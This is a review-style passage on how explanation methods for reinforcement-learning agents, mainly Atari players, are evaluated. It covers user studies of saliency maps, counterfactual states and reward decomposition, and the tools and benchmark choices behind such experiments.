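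Shapley values can miss the shortcut for a similar reason. Beechey and colleagues fill in hidden features from states that the agent actually visits, which avoids impossible screens. But if the ball's and paddle's positions can each be inferred from the other, hiding one loses no information. Suppose the agent moves up with probability 0.9 when either position is known and 0.3 when neither is. Each position then receives a credit of 0.3, even if the network reads only the paddle's. Filling in the two positions independently would distinguish their contributions, but it would also create screens that never occur in normal play.

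Rewards and simulated futures can't show which cue a Pong agent relies on, because a returned ball is worth the same whichever cue the agent used. Futures simulated by an agent's own model of the game can also be wrong even when the agent plays well. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested the models inside five Pong agents that learn to predict the game and use those predictions in training. The models were clearly weaker than the agents' play suggested, and a similar gap was widespread across a benchmark of 26 Atari games.

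## Do the explanations help people?

An explanation can be accurate but useless to the person who receives it. One example would be a list of how each of the 28,224 values in an Atari agent's input affects its output. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers run user studies, comparing how well people do a task with and without it.

Each of these studies measures one or more of understanding, trust and satisfaction. Understanding is how accurately a person can describe the agent, for instance by identifying what it ignores, what its goal is or what it will do next. Trust is harder to measure because more of it is not always better. People should rely on an agent only for the jobs it does well, so one way to test trust is to ask them to choose an agent for a job. Satisfaction is how people rate the explanation on a questionnaire.

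### Spotting a faulty agent

Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students to compare two Breakout agents, the one that cheated by reading hint pixels and the control agent that had to use the game itself. The students first watched ordinary videos of both agents, which played almost identically, and said which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. The number who picked the control agent rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%). The number who picked the cheating agent fell from 15 to 8, and 5 could not tell either time.

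The study had no separate control group, so some students may have changed their answer because they were watching a second time or because they sensed that the maps were supposed to change it. The final result also isn't overwhelming, since if the 26 students who chose an agent had guessed at random, 18 or more would have been right about 4% of the time.

The students also said what each agent mainly relied on. From the plain videos, 21 thought the cheating agent relied on the ball. With the maps, 21 named the hint pixels. Only 18 picked the control agent as more robust, so at least three students noticed the hints without drawing the intended conclusion. Seeing what a map highlights is evidently easier than working out what it means for the agent's play.

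Before setting people a harder task with their counterfactual states, Olson and colleagues checked whether the generated frames looked real. Thirty people played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Genuine frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the generator 1.93. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the genuine and generated frames, but this is weak evidence that people find them equally convincing, because the averages were almost a full point apart.

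In the main study, 60 other people tried to identify a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Olson and colleagues had first tried other blind spots, but most were unsuitable for a test. An agent that could see only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers, so both flaws were obvious. Hiding the barriers made no difference because the agent learned where they were. The agent that could not see its ship scored about as well as the normal one, though it needed 160 million steps of training.

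Each participant in Olson and colleagues' study watched one full game by each agent, said which agent was malfunctioning, and guessed which of four kinds of object that agent could not see. They then studied 20 screenshots with explanations, ten for each agent, and answered the same questions again. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual states as explanations, and the other half saw the nearest real frames from recorded play.

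With generated states, the number of people who identified the faulty agent rose from 17 of 30 (57%) to 27 of 30 (90%). This result is solid even though the same people answered twice. Only three people did not identify the faulty agent at the end, so at most three can have switched away from the right answer. In that worst case, 13 people switched to it, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time.

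The participants also got much better at naming the fault. Nobody in either group named the ship after watching the videos, although random guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers among 60 people. People had formed wrong theories from the videos. One participant thought the faulty agent could not see the barriers, because the barriers were more damaged on the ship's side. After the explanations, 18 of the 30 who saw generated states picked the right agent and named the ship, compared with 5 of the 30 who saw real frames.

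The nearest real frames seem to have confused people. The share who identified the faulty agent fell from 63% (19 people) to 47% (14 people). The number who were wrong stayed at nine, while the number who could not tell rose from two to seven. Many of these frames differed from the original in ways unrelated to the agent's choice, and some showed the ship in a different position, which hid the fault people were looking for.

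The paper contradicts itself about this fall. Where it reports the drop from 63% to 47%, it gives a p-value of 0.1432, which means that chance alone would often produce a change this large. An earlier passage says that people were "significantly more successful" with both kinds of explanation and gives a p-value of 0.0009 for the real frames. The claim of greater success is almost certainly a mistake, since the table of results shows fewer correct answers and the paper's own discussion says that their number decreased. The smaller p-value probably comes from a test of whether the answers changed in any direction. If the first answers (9 wrong, 19 right, 2 unsure) serve as the expected numbers, the standard chi-square formula gives:

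(9 − 9)²/9 + (14 − 19)²/19 + (7 − 2)²/2 = 13.8

This corresponds to a p-value of just under 0.001, and the same calculation reproduces the 0.0011 reported in the text for generated states. Most of the 13.8 comes from the last term, for the people who could no longer tell, so the change detected was towards confusion.

The generated states also succeeded partly because of how Olson and colleagues presented them. Participants saw a third picture that highlighted the differences between the two frames, and at the end they saw a chart of their own answers about which objects each agent responded to. When people rated which part had helped with each screenshot, the most common answer for generated states was "mostly highlights". One participant said the chart had the most influence. The 90% result therefore applies to the whole display, and nobody knows how people would have done with the counterfactual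 frames alone.

### Choosing the moments to show

To describe an agent's general strategy, people need to see more than one scene, and somebody has to choose the scenes. Several studies leave this choice to HIGHLIGHTS, the method that ranks states by how much is at stake. In the Pac-Man version that Septon, Huber and colleagues used in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, it works as follows:

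1. Let the trained agent play 1,000 games and record every state with its Q-values.
2. Score each state by the gap between the best and the second-best action.
3. Pick the states with the highest scores, but leave out any that come within ten steps of one already chosen or look very similar to it.
4. Show five of them, each as a short clip that starts ten states earlier and ends ten states later.

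The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV variant adds the check for similar-looking states to the original method. Without that check, a summary could consist of five nearly identical escapes from a ghost.

The score in the second step also differs from the original. It is the gap between the two best actions, while the original uses the gap between the best and the worst. The Pac-Man agents could push the joystick diagonally, but the game converts a diagonal push into an ordinary move. The agents mostly ignored these actions and gave them low Q-values. If left is worth 8, right 7.9 and an unused diagonal 0, the original formula gives the state a score of 8, although the choice between left and right hardly matters. The new formula gives 0.1. But it works only because the agents' estimates for diagonals are wrong. An accurate agent would give a diagonal the same value as the move it becomes, so its two best actions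 would sometimes tie, and the state would score 0 even if the choice of direction mattered a lot.

Summaries of an agent's play help people considerably more when the moments are well chosen. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries of Pac-Man agents with summaries of moments that were simply likely to occur in play. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were better at comparing the performance of pairs of agents and describing each agent's strategy, and they were more satisfied.

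Huber and colleagues also laid saliency maps over half of the summaries. The maps helped people identify some of the information an agent relied on, but in most cases they didn't significantly improve performance. Septon and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows which parts of the screen matter but not how they affect the decision, and because details are hard to read in a moving video. The students who spotted the hint pixels had an easier task because they only had to notice a bright patch where there should have been none. Puri and colleagues studied people's responses to saliency maps in chess and conclude that SARFA's maps are easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

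### Working out what an agent is after

An agent's fault may be visible from an object it ignores. It is harder to tell apart working agents that pursue different goals. In 2023 Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual states help with this, using three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One had the ordinary reward, under which blue ghosts bring the most points. Another was rewarded only for power pills, and the third received one point for every step it survived.

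For each agent, participants saw five moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They then chose, from a list of six objects, up to two that mattered most to the agent's strategy. They scored a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one, and Pac-Man never counted as a wrong choice. The maximum total was 3, and picking at random from the possible answers would give about 0.29.

One group saw only the moments. The other two groups could also move a slider under each picture to turn it into a counterfactual state, which came either from the older generator of Olson and colleagues or from the new one, GANterfactual-RL:

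- The 30 people without counterfactual states scored 0.8 on average.
- The 28 who saw states from the older generator scored 1.18.
- The 23 who saw states from the new generator scored 1.65.

Each group began with 30 people, so all nine exclusions came from the two groups with explanations. Huber and colleagues excluded people who gave nonsensical answers, finished far too quickly or never looked at a counterfactual state. The last rule could not apply to the comparison group, which saw no counterfactual states, so the study may have removed careless people only from the groups with explanations. If the seven people missing from the new generator's group had scored 0.8, like the comparison group, its average would have been 1.45. If all seven had scored zero, it would have been 1.27. The new generator would probably still have an advantage over no explanation, but its advantage over the older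 generator looks less certain. The researchers had calculated beforehand that they needed 28 people per group, and the new generator's group ended with 23.

The researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. This is legitimate because they registered the study in advance, but it makes a predicted difference easier to establish. The new generator beat no explanation with a p-value of 0.001, which would still be convincing if doubled for a two-tailed test. It beat the older generator with a p-value of 0.038, which would double to about 0.08.

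Huber and colleagues expected the older generator's frames to mislead people because the frames so rarely produced the intended action, but this prediction was wrong. They tested whether the group without explanations did better, and the p-value of 0.953 means that the results pointed strongly in the opposite direction. They then state that even the older generator's frames improved understanding. The averages are consistent with that, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09, so the benefit is worth testing again but is not yet established.

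### Why frames that fail might still help

The older generator's claims that the agent would turn around in an altered scene were usually false. Yet participants who read them scored, if anything, higher than people who read no explanation.

One explanation is that the scoring didn't test whether the generated frames would change the agent's action. People only had to name an object, and a generator can draw attention to the right object even if it changes that object in the wrong way. If the ghosts move or vanish in frame after frame, viewers will conclude that the agent's choices depend on the ghosts, whether or not the new frames change its action. For the hidden ship, too, participants only had to notice that it never moved in the faulty agent's frames.

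The frames may instead have helped by making people look more closely. Someone who moves a slider under five pictures will probably study them more closely than someone who just sees the pictures, though total time on the tasks differed little between the groups. A further control group could test this by using frames that a generator had made for a different agent. If people scored just as well with those frames, the benefit would come from looking more closely rather than from the information in the frames.

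### Ranking an agent's priorities

Reward decomposition shows the value an agent expects from each kind of reward, so it should help people judge which rewards the agent prioritizes. Septon and colleagues tested this with 127 online workers who saw driving agents and 159 who saw Pac-Man agents. These counts exclude people who failed an attention check or finished too fast. For each pair of rewards, such as power pills and ordinary pills, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them.

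The answers were not obvious from the reward settings. One Pac-Man agent received 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but it concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them.

Septon and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. Two saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and two saw randomly chosen moments. In each pair, one group watched short videos and the other saw still pictures with bars showing the separate reward values. The bars improved people's answers in both games, however the moments were chosen. HIGHLIGHTS made a significant difference only in Pac-Man, and only for people without the bars.

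The groups shown the bars also saw still pictures, while the groups without them watched videos. Still pictures give people more time to think but remove the movement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bars. The task also suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants were asked which reward the agent valued more, and the bars show the value of each reward. For the Pac-Man agents, the researchers had worked out the right answers partly by watching the agents' Q-values, so the bars showed participants some of the evidence used to determine those answers.

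People did much worse when an agent's preferences were close. One Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills. People who saw both HIGHLIGHTS moments and bars recognised this 31% of the time, compared with 12% for those who saw random videos. Both rates are below the one in three expected from guessing among three possible answers, so saying that the combination misled people less is more accurate than saying that it helped, as Septon and colleagues do.

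### Two explanations at once

Amitai and colleagues compared explanation types directly, using COViz, the method that shows what would have followed from the agent's second-best action. In a driving simulator, 115 people judged the priorities of three agents. Four groups of 27 to 31 people each saw a different kind of explanation, and their average shares of correct answers were:

- 31% with a summary of selected moments and nothing else;
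- 42% with COViz;
- 45% with reward decomposition;
- 64% with COViz and reward decomposition together.

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone, while the difference between COViz and reward decomposition could easily be due to chance. In a second study, 49 people used all three kinds of explanation, each for a different agent, and the results were nearly the same as in the first, at 40%, 48% and 63%. People always saw the combination last in that study, so practice may have helped. Practice can't explain the result of the first study, though, because each person saw only one kind of explanation.

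It makes sense that the two work well together, since the bars show how much the agent expects from changing lanes and the video shows what changing lanes leads to. One participant said the explanations were much more confusing separately. It is less clear how much either helps alone. Amitai and colleagues say that both led to better-than-random answers, but 42% and 45% correct would be better than random only if people had more than two possible answers. They report a significant advantage over the plain summary only for the combination.

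They also repeated the study with moments chosen at random from play. When the moments were informative, all the explanations helped about equally. When they weren't, only the combination did better than chance. Even a good explanation of an uninformative moment doesn't help much, which is another reason the choice of moments matters.

Anderson and colleagues found something similar in 2019 when they compared how well people understood an agent in a simple strategy game with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Two later accounts of the results differ. According to Amitai and colleagues, only the combination led to a significant improvement over no explanation. Huber and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reward bars alone also had a significant effect, and that the effect of saliency maps fell just short of significance (p = 0.086). In both accounts, the combination did better than saliency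 maps alone.

### Predicting the next move

Anderson and colleagues also tested whether people could predict what an agent would do, as one might expect of someone who understands it. Saliency maps gave no clear advantage. Olson and colleagues report that participants in studies of this kind sometimes did worse than random guessing, because the agents succeeded in ways that people found unintuitive. Partly for this reason, Olson and colleagues asked their own participants to identify a faulty agent instead.

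Madumal and colleagues had more success with explanations that follow a causal chain from an action to the reward. In their study, 120 people watched an agent play StarCraft II, received explanations and then predicted its actions. The causal explanations led to better predictions than two simpler kinds. The agent had only four actions, such as building a supply depot, and each belonged to a recognisable plan. In an Atari game, the next move is often a small correction that lasts a fraction of a second, so even a person who fully understood the agent's plan could mispredict it.

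### Choosing the right agent

In the 2023 study, Huber and colleagues also tested trust. For each pair of the three Ms. Pac-Man agents, they asked participants which one they would choose to score more points for them and which to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual state led to significantly better choices, even though people who saw the newer kind had understood the agents' strategies better. According to Huber and colleagues, the 2021 study of saliency maps had a similar result.

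The likely reason is that people can know what an agent is trying to do without knowing how well its strategy works. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more. The agent trained to survive lasted about 6,490 steps per game but scored 944 points, while the agent with the ordinary reward lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036 points. A participant could correctly conclude that the first agent avoids ghosts and then wrongly choose it to score points. To choose well, people need to know about outcomes, which a counterfactual state doesn't show. A table of average scores would have answered both questions, so in practice nobody would need an explanation to make this choice.

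### Satisfaction is a poor guide

People's ratings of explanations often don't match how much the explanations help. In the first study by Amitai and colleagues, the group that saw only a summary gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, and answered 31% of the questions correctly. The group that saw the combined explanation rated it 5.29 and answered 64% correctly. Only the difference in correct answers was significant. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first among the three kinds of explanation, and 26 ranked the combination last, although they had done best with it. Some found it too much to take in.

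Counterfactual states did worse. In the study by Huber and colleagues, people who saw no counterfactual states rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5 after the first task, while those who saw the older generator's frames rated theirs at 3.20. The researchers report that the new generator's frames did not increase satisfaction, but the frames probably lowered it. The researchers tested only for the increase they had predicted and got a p-value of 0.996, so a test for a decrease would have given about 0.004. Several participants complained about visual flaws in the frames, which also take extra effort to interpret.

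A developer who chose an explanation by its ratings could therefore pick the one that teaches people least. Satisfaction still matters, because people may stop using an explanation they find tiring, even if it would help them.

### What each type has helped with

| Study | Explanation | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | Saliency maps | Pick the sounder of two agents | 35.5% before, 58.1% after |
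| Huber and colleagues, 2021 | Saliency maps added to summaries | Compare agents and describe strategies | No significant gain in most cases |
| Olson and colleagues | Generated counterfactual states | Find the agent with the hidden ship | 57% before, 90% after |
| Olson and colleagues | Nearest real frames | Find the agent with the hidden ship | 63% before, 47% after |
| Huber and colleagues, 2023 | Counterfactual states, new generator | Name the object each agent pursues | 1.65 out of 3, against 0.8 without |
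| Huber and colleagues, 2023 | Counterfactual states, either generator | Choose an agent for a job | No significant gain |
| Septon and colleagues | Reward decomposition | Rank an agent's priorities | Significant gain in both games |
| Amitai and colleagues, first study | COViz with reward decomposition | Rank an agent's priorities | 64%, against 31% with a summary only |
| Madumal and colleagues | Causal chains | Predict the agent's actions | Better than two simpler explanations |

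Each type of explanation has helped mainly with the question it answers most directly. Saliency maps helped people notice when an agent relied on something it should not have, but did little to help them understand its strategy. Counterfactual states helped people see which objects an agent ignores or pursues. Reward decomposition helped them rank an agent's priorities, particularly when they could also watch the outcomes of different actions. Causal chains helped them predict an agent's next step in a game with a few meaningful actions. Most participants were students or online workers with little knowledge of AI, so these results may not hold for developers, who know what to look for and can run follow-up tests.

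Huber and colleagues compare three studies of how well people understood agents' strategies, in which participants achieved 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps, 50% with counterfactual states and 60% with reward decomposition. (The 50% seems slightly too low, since a score of 1.65 out of 3 is 55%.) They conclude that counterfactual states come close to reward decomposition without needing a specially built agent.

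The figures can't support such a ranking, because the tasks were not equally hard. In the reward decomposition study, people chose among three answers, so guessing would give about 33%. In the counterfactual study, only 2 of the 21 possible answers earned the point, so guessing would give about 10%. A simple correction measures how far people got from guessing to a perfect score:

corrected score = (score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

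Reward decomposition then scores (0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 40%, and counterfactual states score (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 50%, which reverses their order. The corrected order is no more trustworthy than the first, because the studies also used different agents, and an agent that chases ghosts across the screen is easier to understand than one that slightly prefers ghosts to pills.

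## Why Atari is used to test explanations, and how far its results carry

In both these user studies and the tests of faithfulness, most of the agents played Atari games. Researchers originally adopted the games to compare how well learning programs play.

### A benchmark built to compare scores

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, set out to measure general competence, the ability of one program to learn many tasks without being adjusted for each. They wanted varied tasks that people find interesting and that somebody else had designed, so that researchers could not shape them to suit their own methods. The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, had more than 500 games and was simple enough to emulate at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times normal speed.

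Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents on five games and tested them on 50 others picked at random from a longer list. The agents beat simple baselines on 40 of the 55 games, though some of the baselines did surprisingly well. In Asterix, repeating one joystick action for the whole game could score 650 points, while a person new to Atari games averaged 620.

The games became the standard benchmark after 2015, when Mnih and a larger group published an expanded version of their 2013 agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Nature*. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes DQN as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games. Later agents passed the standard human scores in every game, as Blüml and colleagues recount.

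Those human scores depend heavily on how people played. For *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded four amateurs playing a version that pauses at every frame until the player acts. They averaged 439.7 points in Breakout and 28,031 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 31.8 and 15,693 for the people in the 2015 DQN study. One of the best agents of the time scored 612.5 and 6,283.5, so it beat the *Atari-HEAD* players at Breakout but was far behind them at Ms. Pac-Man.

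Explanations can also differ between two agents trained on the same game, depending on how training treats a lost life. The 2015 training procedure ended an episode whenever the agent lost a life, while Machado and colleagues recommend ending it only when the game is over. If a lost life ends the episode, the ghost at the junction threatens all the agent's future reward. If play continues, the agent can still expect points from its remaining lives, so the ghost is a weaker reason to go left.

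### What the games offer to explanation research

Testing an explanation method requires an agent that plays well and whose reasons nobody can read from its weights. Atari research supplies many such agents, often already trained. People can also learn a game in a few minutes and then judge the explanations, whereas judging explanations of a medical policy would require doctors.

An Atari screen shows a few separate objects, so a claim such as "the ghost mattered" has a clear meaning, and researchers can test it by moving the ghost. They can also plant a flaw and check whether the explanation reveals it, as they did with the hint pixels and the hidden ship.

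Atari games have at most 18 actions, so "another action" is easy to define. But some of these actions do the same thing, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) gives its agents all 18 in every game. A counterfactual state in which the agent switches from "right" to an equivalent action explains nothing. Bellemare and colleagues' search agent tried each action from the same position, compared the resulting emulator states and treated actions with identical results as one. An explanation method could use the same check to discard equivalent actions.

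That check, like the replays of other moves, relies on saving and restoring the game, which the ALE has allowed from the start.

Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) argue in *Toybox* that the length of a game's code is a poor measure of its difficulty, since some mathematical games can be defined by two numbers but have a vast number of positions. They are answering critics who think Atari games are too simple to be a good test because their code is so short (a cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes). They also argue that researchers still understand little about how agents play even "solved" games such as Breakout. This is a good reason to study Atari agents, but it doesn't show that findings about them apply elsewhere.

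### Tools for changing one thing at a time

The ALE can restore a saved game state, but it doesn't identify which byte of memory holds a ghost's location, and the games' source code is not public. Researchers have therefore either rewritten the games or worked out what the bytes in memory represent.

Tosch and colleagues rewrote three Atari games as Toybox, which can pause a game, export its full state as readable data, accept an edited version and continue from there. Toybox draws about 230,000 Breakout frames per second, compared with 52,000 for the ALE. The copies are not exact, so Tosch and colleagues compared the scores of agents trained on each version and found them similar enough. Strictly speaking, though, the results of a Toybox experiment apply to a close imitation of the Atari game.

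In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) kept the original games and labelled the variables in the games' memory. They used commented disassemblies, reconstructions of the game code with notes by enthusiasts. Their tool, AtariARI, gives 17 variables for Ms. Pac-Man, including the ghosts' positions.

In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) turn the game's memory into a list of objects with positions, sizes and colours. To decode the memory, they let agents play while a simple program found the objects on screen by colour, and looked for bytes that changed along with each object's position. They could then edit a byte and see what moved. Reading the list from memory is about 50 times faster than finding the objects by colour. Visual detection can also record the wrong position. In the first version of *The Atari Data Scraper* (Pierson,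 Ventura and Taylor, 2021), Ms. Pac-Man's outline sometimes merged with a nearby wall, and her recorded position jumped away for one step.

| Tool | What it provides | Games covered |
|---|---|---|
| Toybox | Rewritten games with an editable state | 3 |
| AtariARI | Labels for bytes of memory | 22 |
| OCAtari | Lists of objects, from memory or from the screen | 44 from memory, 46 from the screen |
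| HackAtari | Ready-made changes to the games | 16 in 2024, more than 33 in 2025 |
| Atari-HEAD | Recordings of people's moves and gaze | 20 |

HackAtari changes games by overwriting their memory while they run. In Freeway, for example, setting ten bytes to zero turns all the cars black. But an edit can fail without warning. Pong stores the opponent's paddle position in two places and immediately overwrites one of them, so only a change to the other has an effect. A researcher who edited the wrong byte might conclude that the agent ignores the opponent.

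Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, also trained agents on the altered games, which provides a useful control. These are average scores for agents trained with PPO:

| Change to the game | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the change | Trained and tested on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
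| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

The new Ms. Pac-Man maze is no harder to learn than the old one, so the drop to 456 must come from what the agent learned in the original maze. In Kangaroo, however, agents trained from scratch without enemies also scored nothing, although Delfosse and colleagues claim that agents consistently master the altered games. The enemies were probably the only easy source of points, so the drop shows where the agent's points came from but isn't evidence that it relied on a misleading cue on the screen.

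It is also unclear whether people find the new maze easier. In the 2024 experiments, which averaged scores from at least three people per game, human scores rose from 4,592 to 6,149 but varied very widely. Human scores fell in the larger 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues, who suggest that players were tired or had learned safe routes that didn't work in the new maze.

Atari-HEAD contains 117 hours of human play and 328 million gaze measurements, which researchers can compare with a saliency map. The game paused at every frame because people take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at full speed their moves would be responses to earlier screens. However, a map's agreement with human gaze is no evidence that it faithfully shows what the policy relies on.

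### One intervention from start to finish

A favourite claim about Breakout agents is that they deliberately dig tunnels through the wall. When Atrey and colleagues moved a tunnel, they measured the brightness of a saliency map. Tosch and colleagues tested the behaviour itself, by recording how soon an agent hit the last brick in a tunnel:

1. They trained a PPO agent on Toybox Breakout for 50 million steps.
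2. They chose one brick and deleted all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel that needed one more hit.
3. The game drew the new wall itself, and the agent played on with one life and a four-minute limit.
4. They counted the steps until the chosen brick disappeared, and took the median over repeated games.
5. They did the same for every other brick in the wall.

An agent that aims at unfinished tunnels should clear the remaining brick quickly wherever it is. Tosch and colleagues expected the results to be roughly symmetrical across the wall. Instead, the agent quickly cleared bricks in one column near the centre, took somewhat longer on the column to its left and some bricks at the upper left, and took about equally long on all the rest. The median time to clear the brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The researchers also watched the games and saw the agent send the ball to the same places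 whatever the wall looked like.

This is strong evidence against a general ability to aim at tunnels. The agent may still have learned to dig in one particular place, which would look like a deliberate strategy in an ordinary game. The test also lacks a baseline. A brick near the ball's usual path will fall early even if the agent isn't aiming, so the researchers should have compared how long each brick lasted with how long the same brick lasts in a full wall. They also report the result for only one agent.

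The agent did better in another of their tests, usually coping well when they launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of which never occur in training. But when the ball travelled straight up and down, the agent sometimes kept returning it from the exact centre of the paddle and made no progress.

To intervene on a moving object, an experimenter has to know what makes it move. The enemies in Amidar, for example, appear to follow a fixed list of positions. Moving one has almost no effect, because one step later it jumps to the next position on the list. Tosch and colleagues therefore had to give the enemies new rules of movement before they could test whether an agent avoids them.

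### Memorised games and the sticky joystick

The original console has no source of random numbers, so memorised moves can work. Machado and colleagues showed this with an agent called the Brute. It records the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

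The Brute makes almost every move because it comes next in the best sequence found so far. But a spectator watching it play Space Invaders would probably say that it was dodging a missile.

Machado and colleagues' solution was the random repeat that is now the default setting. They call it sticky actions and recommend a probability, ς, of 0.25 at every frame. The probability that a new action starts exactly k frames late is:

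ςᵏ · (1 − ς)

(The paper prints the formula with ς and 1 − ς exchanged.) Three-quarters of new actions therefore start on time. If the agent holds each choice for four frames, the choice is lost entirely only 0.25⁴ of the time, or about once in 256 decisions. This barely affects a player who reacts to the screen. But a memorised sequence with 20 changes of action has only a 0.3% chance of running exactly on time. The average scores show the difference:

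| Game | The Brute, no repeats | The Brute, 25% repeats | DQN, no repeats | DQN, 25% repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Other researchers had tried starting each game with a random number of idle moves. That has no effect in Freeway, and other games become deterministic again once the idle moves end. Sticky actions keep the game uncertain throughout. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turns them on by default. Sticky actions typically lower scores in Dopamine, but the stronger of two agents still scores higher.

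In the 60-game comparison by Machado and colleagues, sticky actions lowered the scores of both learning methods in only three games. Two of those were Breakout and Pong, which are often used in explanation research. The lower scores don't prove that the agents had memorised anything, since a late paddle movement can also lose the ball.

Sticky actions prevent an agent from playing without using the screen, but the agent can still ignore relevant things on it. For example, it can recognise a certain junction and always turn left there, whatever the ghosts are doing. Blüml and colleagues trained their agents with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, and those agents still did much worse in a changed Ms. Pac-Man maze.

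Atrey and colleagues note that determinism gave them a more stable basis for interpreting the network's choices. An experimenter can therefore train an agent with sticky actions, then turn them off to compare two versions of a scene.

### Scores, specks and missing ghosts

The score on the screen can act as a clock, because it rises as the game goes on. False scores disrupted the Amidar agent's play, so an agent's reliance on the score is a real danger. Of the 308 variables that Anand and colleagues labelled, 49 are scores, clocks, remaining lives or other displays. OCAtari can leave such displays out of its object lists, but an agent that plays from pixels still receives them unless somebody paints over them.

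The object that determines a policy's choice may be only a few pixels across, like the ball in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues tested two neural networks designed to discover objects in images, using the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. The networks scored 11% and 87% in Pong, and one of them scored 0.4% in Ms. Pac-Man. An explanation method that has to detect objects itself could easily miss the one that determined the choice.

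Objects can also be missing from a frame without having left the game. The console often draws an object only on every other frame, which old televisions hid because their screens kept glowing between frames. Agents usually receive a blend of two successive frames to fill the gaps. If an explanation is tested on a single raw frame, a ghost may be missing from the image even though the console's memory still holds its position.

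Object lists are also incomplete. OCAtari treats the maze in Ms. Pac-Man as background, so an explanation built from its list could mention the ghosts and pills but not the walls.

Even perfect labels leave the main problem of explaining the policy's choices, because the game's memory records where the ghost is but not why the network chose left. Anand and colleagues partly address this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a game variable, such as the ball's position, from the numbers inside a network. In Breakout, probes on the network they had trained to represent the screen scored 0.88 out of 1, while probes on a network with random weights scored 0.51 and always guessing the most common value scored 0.17. An untrained network can therefore contain a good deal of information about the ball, so a successful probe doesn't show that the policy uses that information.

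### The same few games

Bellemare and colleagues drew their test games at random to avoid favouring any method. Explanation researchers usually choose theirs:

| Study | Atari games among its tests | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders | – |
| Puri and colleagues | Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders | Chess |
| Nikulin and colleagues | Beam Rider, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man | – |
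| Atrey and colleagues | Amidar, Breakout | – |
| Rosynski and colleagues | Breakout, Seaquest | – |
| Olson and colleagues | Crazy Climber, Q*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders | – |
| Huber and colleagues, 2022 | Breakout, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders | – |
| Huber and colleagues, 2023 | Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders | – |
| Septon and colleagues | Pac-Man | Highway driving |
| Samadi and colleagues | Pong | Highway and roundabout driving |
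| Towers and colleagues | Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders | – |
| Zuo and colleagues | Ms. Pac-Man | Super Mario, highway driving |

Every study in the table used Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders or a Pac-Man game. These games are familiar to readers and participants, which is one reason Tosch and colleagues give for their choice. They also show the whole playing area, and most of what matters, on one fixed screen. Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must fetch a key from one place to open a door in another, would be a better test of explanations that refer to the distant past or future.

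Altered versions of the games add variety, but because researchers design them, they lose some of the independence that made Atari attractive. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may eventually overfit to their set of changes too. They also acknowledge that results from such stylised games may not transfer to more realistic tasks.

### What carries over to other tasks

Gajcin and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning "only in simplified environments like Gridworld and Atari games". In their abstract, they wrote more cautiously that existing implementations are "usually" limited to toy examples and benchmarks.

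The cautious version is fair, but the stronger one is wrong if it means that only gridworlds and Atari have been used. Gajcin and Dusparic, two of the August 2026 paper's three authors, had already applied ACTER to highway driving and farming, and both COViz and the method of Samadi and colleagues explain driving agents. All of these tasks are small simulations, as is the paper's own bike-sharing scheme, though it is modelled on New York's. Saulières also describes counterfactual methods as under-represented in the field, but his selection of papers ends in 2024.

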